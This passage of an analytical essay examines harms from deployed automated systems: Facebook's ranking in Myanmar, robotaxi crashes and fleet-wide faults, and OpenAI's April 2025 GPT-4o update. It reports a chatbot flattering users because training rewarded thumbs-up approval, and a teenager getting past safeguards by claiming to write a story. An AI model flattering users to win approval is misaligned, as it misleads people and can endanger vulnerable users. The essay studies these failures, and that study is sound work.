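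Amnesty pointed out that many Rohingya had reported hateful posts to Facebook without result, according to TRT World's *Amnesty*. It also relied on the Facebook Papers, internal documents leaked in 2021, which indicated that executives knew the site fuelled the spread of toxic content against ethnic minorities. The ignored reports are good evidence of poor moderation but tell us little about ranking. The leaked papers are more relevant to ranking, although knowing about a general tendency is different from measuring its effect in Myanmar in 2017.

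### Lawsuits that never reached causation

Rohingya refugees sued Meta for $150 billion in California in December 2021, and lawyers sent a claim letter to Facebook's UK office. Rohingya representatives also complained to the OECD, a group of developed economies that has guidelines for responsible business.

On 28 April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the American case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher of what other people write. The refugees objected to how Facebook's algorithms promoted some posts over others, but the court held that this promotion is itself publishing, as the lawyers Forster, Parker and colleagues explain, so the protection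 applied. The refugees asked for a rehearing by the full court, and Meta was opposing the request in June, according to Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026).

Under this reading of the law, an American court can dismiss such a case without examining what the algorithm did, so the ruling is not evidence that ranking was harmless.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. The group found 612 posts with hate speech serious enough to call for action and assessed 232 of them, all from Facebook, against international standards. The study shows that hate speech persisted on Facebook after the bans of 2018, but it was not designed to test what caused the violence of 2017.

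### How much of the harm came from ranking

The claim that Facebook contributed to the massacres can mean that there might have been less violence if Facebook had never come to Myanmar, if it had removed hateful posts sooner, or if it had shown the same posts in chronological order. Only the last claim is about how Facebook ranked posts.

Much of the violence would probably have happened without Facebook. Myanmar does not recognise the Rohingya as citizens, and the state was persecuting them before most people in the country were online. The refugee who brought the American lawsuit fled after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Soldiers acting under orders also don't need Facebook to persuade them, and the international court attributed the genocide to the security forces and other state organs,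 whose actions it found systematic.

Facebook could have mattered more for civilians. The court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces (*ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, Mail & Guardian, 2026). At a hearing in January 2026, a lawyer for Gambia, which brought the case, described a video posted on Facebook in August 2017 in which a soldier spoke of clearing Rohingya villages and said, "If you can carry a sword, carry a sword" (*Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears*, Johnson, 2026). Years of such material may also have made other citizens less likely to object to the army's campaign.

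However, the court rejected Gambia's separate claim that the state had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. The ruling concerned Myanmar's legal responsibility, so it leaves open whether Facebook posts influenced anyone, but it means that the genocide verdict cannot be used as proof that they did.

The military's propaganda is the best documented part of what happened on Facebook in Myanmar. The New York Times reported in October 2018, in an investigation summarised by Transcend, that the military had used the platform for years to spread hate and false news. This was misuse, and it didn't depend entirely on ranking. Someone who followed a military page would have seen its posts in a chronological feed too. Rumours also spread through Messenger and secret groups, where people could read them without the News Feed.

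Ranking could have added to the harm by moving hateful posts above milder ones and showing them to people who didn't follow the accounts that posted them. That part of the harm would count as misalignment, since Facebook wanted engagement and did not want a massacre. The mechanism is plausible because engagement ranking made American users' Twitter timelines angrier and more hostile, and nothing suggests that Burmese users would respond less strongly to such material.

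But most of the best-known evidence about Facebook's formula can't explain the killings, because it concerns the "meaningful social interactions" metric, which Facebook introduced afterward, in 2018. The exception is the extra weight on reaction emojis, which came earlier.

To measure how much ranking contributed, researchers would need to know, besides each post's content, who saw it, whether those people followed its author, and where a chronological feed would have put it. Facebook preserved data in 2018, including content from the accounts it removed, and had begun to give data to UN investigators by August 2020.

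There is strong evidence that the military exploited Facebook and that Facebook was slow to stop it. It is reasonable to believe that Facebook's ranking algorithm widened the audience for hatred, but nobody has shown by how much, or how many deaths resulted. Amnesty's conclusion that the company "substantially contributed" to the harm is therefore better supported as a judgement on its overall conduct than as a finding about its algorithm.

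If ranking caused even 1 per cent of the deaths, that would be about 100 people, twice the number in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The 1 per cent is hypothetical, and ranking's actual effect could be larger or close to zero. But even someone who doubts that Facebook was a main cause of the genocide cannot assume that the harm was contained.

### Why the same kind of feed was more dangerous in Myanmar

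The damage from a hateful post depends on whether anyone removes or contradicts it and on what its readers are able to do. In the American experiments, a more hostile feed changed readers' survey answers slightly. Those readers could easily find other news, and no army was preparing to drive out the people they were reading about.

Facebook was the main source of news for many people in Myanmar, and teachers, politicians and religious leaders posted some of the prejudice themselves. People who might have contradicted it faced online harassment and prosecution. A court convicted two Reuters journalists under a colonial-era secrets law after they investigated the security forces in northern Rakhine State, where most of the violence took place. BSR found that activists and minorities were censoring themselves because of the abuse on Facebook, so the feed was losing posts that could have countered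 the prejudice.

The time to stop was also very long, at six years from the first concerns that BSR recorded to the ban on the military's leaders. Facebook was technically able to remove their accounts at any time, but it lacked enough people who could read Burmese and a strong enough reason to act on what local groups told it. By August 2018, the ban could limit further propaganda but could not undo the deaths or bring the refugees home. About 1.2 million Rohingya now live in Bangladesh, including people who fled earlier violence.

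Facebook had expanded in Myanmar much faster than it built the means to supervise its platform there. A trial with American users would have missed the danger, and an average across all users would hardly have shown it, because Myanmar's 20 million users were about 1 per cent of the platform's more than 2 billion.

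## Self-driving cars: single crashes and faults shared by a fleet

A self-driving car acts without anyone approving each move, so by the reasoning of Amodei and colleagues it should be more dangerous than a feed that only recommends content. But a car can injure only the people close to it, and a crash is hard to miss. State officials intervened within weeks of serious crashes involving an Uber car and a Cruise car. Waymo's trouble has been different, because thousands of its cars run the same software and can all make the same mistake.

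### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

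| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
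| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual behaviour of objects of that type. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them, it typically treated the object as stationary, or predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The car therefore tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of it. Uber had also not programmed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk,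 although it trained its human operators to watch for them.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. It limited the system's braking to 0.71 g, though the car was capable of about 0.92 g on that road, and also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. It sounded no alert when the wait began. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the car slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

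Some popular accounts of the crash contain errors. The NTSB found that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, although Smart Cities Dive reported that "pedestrian" was among the labels it tried. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, but Uber's system could still brake in an emergency within the limits above. An article called *Blind Spot* incorrectly states that Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking. The car's video also makes the road look much darker than investigators found it when they visited at night. In the video, the woman appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before the impact.

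Uber had turned off Volvo's system because its radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritize one system over the other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in an independent track test, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes, so the conflict had been fixable.

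The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

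Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. An operator who has seen a car handle the same street correctly dozens of times has little reason to expect a failure. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at noticing a failure when a system seldom fails. This supports the earlier suspicion that a lower failure rate can lengthen the time to stop.

Most of what went wrong in the software was incompetence. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The braking rule is harder to classify because the system did what its designers intended, but they had given too much weight to avoiding false alarms and relied on a person who wasn't watching. Better perception would have reduced the false alarms and so weakened the reason for the rule. It would not have helped someone who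 stepped out suddenly from behind a parked van, because the rule would still have prevented hard braking when braking could make the crash less severe but not avoid it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the taxi hit her too. Cruise called the second impact unavoidable. The taxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Luu's notes on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise.

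The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to findings by the engineering firm Exponent quoted in Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape between two cars because it clears the road, but it was very dangerous here because a person was under the car.

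This failure was also mainly incompetence, since the same rules would have kept the car still if it had identified the collision correctly. But somebody also had to decide what the car should do when it might have misjudged a crash. A rule to stay still until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have led to more blocked streets.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the company had not disclosed certain details of what had happened in its first meetings with regulators, according to Self Drive News. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also oversees robotaxis in the state, suspended Cruise too.

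Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). The firm concluded that Cruise had wrongly relied on a video of the crash instead of telling regulators all the relevant facts. *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) reported that the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality but found no intentional deception.

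There was reason to be cautious about that verdict. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging.

### What limits the harm from one car

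Both crashes did permanent harm, but the harm could not spread. A car can only damage what is within a few feet of it, and it usually does no further damage once it has stopped. In the terms used earlier, severity was high for the victim and persistence was low. An engagement-ranked feed is nearly the opposite, with low severity for each user and high persistence.

Crashes also leave evidence that the company does not control, such as witness accounts, police reports and footage from other people's cameras. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Cruise's omission shows that such a rule is weaker when a company leaves out important facts. It was obvious that the taxi had hit a pedestrian, but regulators depended partly on Cruise to tell them about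 the car's more alarming behavior afterward.

When officials learn of a danger, they can take a whole fleet off the road. Uber stopped its tests in every city the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona suspended its right to test there a week later. The company resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits. Officials can suspend a fleet before engineers have found the fault.

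A recall deals with a known defect, as when Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how their software responded after a collision. Recalls work better where the authorities have examined a company's plans in advance. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process for automated test cars before the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, and for not creating one afterwards.

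### More miles and less harm per mile

Keeping a fleet off the road leads to more injuries if its cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them. Waymo claims that its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025.

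Waymo's own researchers compare its cars' crashes per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas where the company operates. The result depends heavily on that estimate, because drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police and some roads are more dangerous than others. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a firm comparison of deaths, since American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The claimed difference in injury rates, however, is so large that a moderate error in the estimate would not remove it.

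With such a gap, robotaxis can hurt more people as deployment grows and still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and robotaxis have 0.2. Over 100 million miles, the robotaxis have 20 injury crashes. If their mileage grows tenfold, they have 200, which is 800 fewer than the 1,000 human drivers would have had.

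This works only if robotaxi trips replace trips people would otherwise have driven. A ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would have taken otherwise, adds risk. Still, the example shows that the earlier formula for expected harm is incomplete, because it counts the harm an AI system does but not the harm it prevents. A rising number of AI accidents is a poor argument against deployment when the alternative is more dangerous.

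Average crash rates mostly reflect ordinary days, when cars fail independently, so they are of little use for estimating the risk that a large part of the fleet fails at once.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Traffic must wait while a bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo explained the fault in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

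Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to the company, this feature caused no school bus violations until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

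This fault comes closer to misalignment than either crash does. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually considerate, but the software put it ahead of staying still while children might be crossing. Waymo's repair reversed that priority. The wrong priority had probably been in the software before August without causing trouble, and a mistaken prediction exposed it. Restoring the old predictions would only have hidden the problem again.

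A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers children on the roads that driver uses, but a fault in how Waymo's software applies the rule affects every car that runs it. This is a common-cause failure, in which the cars share the same error, so it doesn't average out across the fleet.

The same connection makes repairing a fleet much faster than retraining thousands of drivers. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company sent an over-the-air update to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the last car's repair. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, and no collisions resulted from it. Waymo put the fault on public record by filing a recall notice on 10 December, after the repair was complete.

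A company can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a few cars first, but this trial can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once every 100,000 miles and each car drives 150 miles a day. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, the fault would occur four or five times a day. In a trial of 30 cars, it would take an average of 22 days to appear, and a week-long trial would have about a 73 per cent chance of missing it. A longer trial would catch more faults but delay updates that fix dangerous ones.

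Waymo's update did not end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a letter to NHTSA, five of them after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that doesn't explain the later cases. Education Week (2026) reported that incidents continued after the December recall and that the district had documented 23 by late January.

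Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, whereas the update could fix only causes Waymo had identified.

At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB described the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus, so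 the mistake was not unique to robotaxis. But the Waymo car had been behaving safely until the assistant, who was supposed to be a safeguard, overruled it.

### The San Francisco power cut

Three weeks earlier, remote assistance had failed because there was too little of it. According to Fortune (2025), a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went out across the city.

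Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood waiting in the road.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, 10 arrive each minute and nobody waits long. In a power cut, the number rises to 60, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are standing still, and a new request takes five minutes to answer. The queue would eventually level off, because stopped cars reach no new junctions and so send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be blocking traffic.

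According to figures the San Francisco County Transportation Authority gives from a March 2026 hearing, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the December power outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That description is probably more exact, because it refers to Waymo's data and one car can stall several times. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

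Some of the gridlock would have happened without any robotaxis, since human drivers also had to cope with junctions where the traffic lights were out. But human drivers don't all have to wait for the same office to answer them, and they can pull aside for an ambulance without asking anyone.

Mission Local (2025) reported that the backlog began to build at about 5 p.m. and that Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. it was suspending service. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo could suspend new rides with one decision, but it took people and tow trucks to clear the stranded cars from the streets.

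This could happen even if every car followed its instructions correctly. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it was now adapting them to the fleet's current size. The company had planned for the danger of one car entering a junction too soon, but had failed to plan for the danger of hundreds waiting at once. Stopping is a natural fallback when the software is uncertain, because a stationary car is usually safe, but it becomes dangerous when many cars stop at once on streets that firefighters need.

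Waymo responded with an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also makes the cars less cautious, and the school-bus fault was an error of too little caution. A company that adjusts its cars to prevent the latest failure therefore has to check that the change doesn't make the previous one more likely.

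An operator also can't count on repairing a fleet remotely during a disaster. The power cut also took down mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and cars need a connection to receive an update or a remote assistant's answer. Waymo blamed the backlog in its own account and didn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much they contributed. In an earthquake, a backlog and lost connections could both occur while far more people needed ambulances.

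Missy Cummings of George Mason University and the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman argue that companies should meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Their proposal addresses whether a company can still manage its cars when many need help at once, which crash rates per mile don't measure. Regulators would need to know how many remote assistants a company has per car. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose that ratio or say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

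## A chatbot update that flattered its users

As with a robotaxi fleet, a single update can change ChatGPT's behaviour for a huge number of people, because the same model answers all of them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered its users. The company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

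### How thumbs-up ratings changed the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed account, explains how the company trains its models. In the last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

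The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

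OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a new signal can change the outcome. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan.

| Answer | Main signal | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
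| Praises the plan | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The main signal always gives the frank answer a higher score than praise. But once ratings count for more than about 29 per cent of the total, praise gets the higher total, and training pushes the model towards it.

Approval is a reasonable proxy for benefit when someone asks for a recipe or code, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval is a worse proxy when the useful answer is unwelcome. People often rate an answer before they have acted on it, and someone who is told that a bad plan is good doesn't see the criticism that a better answer would have included. If the question is about a quarrel, the other person doesn't get to rate the answer. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.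 That should help, although a user can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that was bad for them.

This was a fairly clear case of misalignment. OpenAI's training rewarded flattery, even though its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly discourages it.

### Tests that passed and testers who had doubts

Before the launch, the model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

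OpenAI also asks experienced employees to talk to each new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Despite these impressions, the company released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weak evidence because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learnt to please would do well on both. The only hint of a problem in the review came from the employees' vague impressions.

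OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Besides paying compliments, the new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

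Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### Low rates and large numbers

In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By October, about 800 million did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

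| Signs in a user's chats | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. They count users in distress, not harm caused by the model. Many of these people would have been in distress even if they had never opened ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it.

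The numbers are also rough. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 as suicidal, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, a third of the 1.2 million. The system also misses some people who are at risk. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Estimating the harm also requires knowing how often the model answers these users badly and how often a bad answer makes things worse. If it answered 1 per cent of the 1.2 million badly, and those answers harmed 1 per cent of the people who received them, 120 people would be harmed each week. Both percentages are invented, and the second would be very hard to measure.

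A short-lived fault can reach many vulnerable people. If the October rate of suicidal planning had applied in April, about 750,000 users would have shown signs of it in the week of the flattering update, though not all of them would have used the new version. By October, OpenAI had 60 per cent more users, so it would have needed a 37.5 per cent lower rate of bad answers to keep the number of bad answers steady.

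### What flattery does in experiments

The update that OpenAI withdrew was extremely flattering, but milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on more than 11,000 prompts. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did.

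Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. One person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park, as The Decoder reported.

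Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the effect of the endorsing replies compared with the critical ones.

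| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects for real conflicts are smaller and probably more realistic. A 10 per cent drop is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were 13 per cent more willing to use the chatbot again. When told that a reply came from an AI system, they trusted it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

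The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one. In that study, 1,364 Americans either talked about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, or used no chatbot.

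The flattering chatbot had small effects compared with the neutral one. Participants' preferences shifted away from the advice of friends and family and toward the chatbot's by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points versus 5.70). They did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility and emotional well-being did not differ measurably.

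In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim's team found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not lead participants to blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference Cheng's team found, but it is not conclusive because blaming someone else is not quite the same as believing oneself to be right.

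A chatbot can also mislead people through flattery without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. For example, a user might be trying to work out a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. The true rule is that the numbers must rise, but the user suspects that they must rise by two. The chatbot offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Both sequences fit the true rule, but the user assumes they were chosen at random. Random sequences would be unlikely to rise by two each time if any rising numbers were allowed, so the user becomes more confident in the wrong rule.

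Suppose the user considers each example ten times as likely under their own rule as under the broader one. If they start 10 per cent sure of their rule, the first example raises that to 53 per cent and the second to 92 per cent. They are now almost certain of a false rule, although they reasoned correctly from true examples. In the paper's experiment, 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, a small effect.

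Flattery is still popular with users. When Ibrahim's team let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very flattering one at 4.47. A company that makes its chatbot franker may therefore get lower ratings, and letting users choose a style would probably leave most of the flattery in place.

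### The lawsuits over suicides

Researchers can't ethically test whether a flattering chatbot makes a suicidal person more likely to die. The main claims that this has happened are allegations in lawsuits against OpenAI.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They say ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood him and encouraged him to hide his plans from his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the conversations continued. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. These details come from *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a critical account by Orlins. Adam died two weeks before the April update,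 so it cannot have contributed to his death.

In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued in California. Four of the cases concern suicides and three concern delusions that led to psychiatric treatment.

Another case involves a victim who was not using the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing, claiming that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue alongside hers in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was about whether the two cases could run in parallel, not whether the allegations are true.

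Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, a year after the rollback. His parents say ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also say it alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life, 23 days before he died.

That case was one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced on 16 October. Two days earlier, eight state attorneys general had filed their own lawsuits, and many of their claims were similar to those Meta had just settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). It was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths when families took their cases to a San Francisco courtroom in November, according to KQED's *Families Suing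 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

The complaints rely on excerpts that one side selected from long chat histories, and a suicide usually has several causes. The complaints also combine two kinds of failure. A chatbot that confirms a delusion is flattering the user, but one that misses signs of danger, or keeps talking when it should direct someone to help, may just be working badly. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged problems of the second kind. It said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked.

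### Whether the rollback contained the harm

OpenAI stopped the April update quickly, about five days after the rollout began. The flattery was so obvious that the company noticed it within a weekend, and because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, it could restore the old version for everyone. But the rollback changed only future answers. It could not undo any decisions users had already made on the model's advice, such as quitting a job or ending a friendship.

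It also left milder flattery in place. To get neutral answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the faulty update, Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove leftover praise and agreement in a second step. This flattery is harder to contain than the April update's because users like it and no single answer looks alarming. As with an engagement-ranked feed, its effects are mild for most people and can go on for years.

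OpenAI's later models do better on the company's own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI asked clinicians to compare answers from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations. It also used automatic scoring to compare the updated GPT-5 with its predecessor.

| Type of conversation | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
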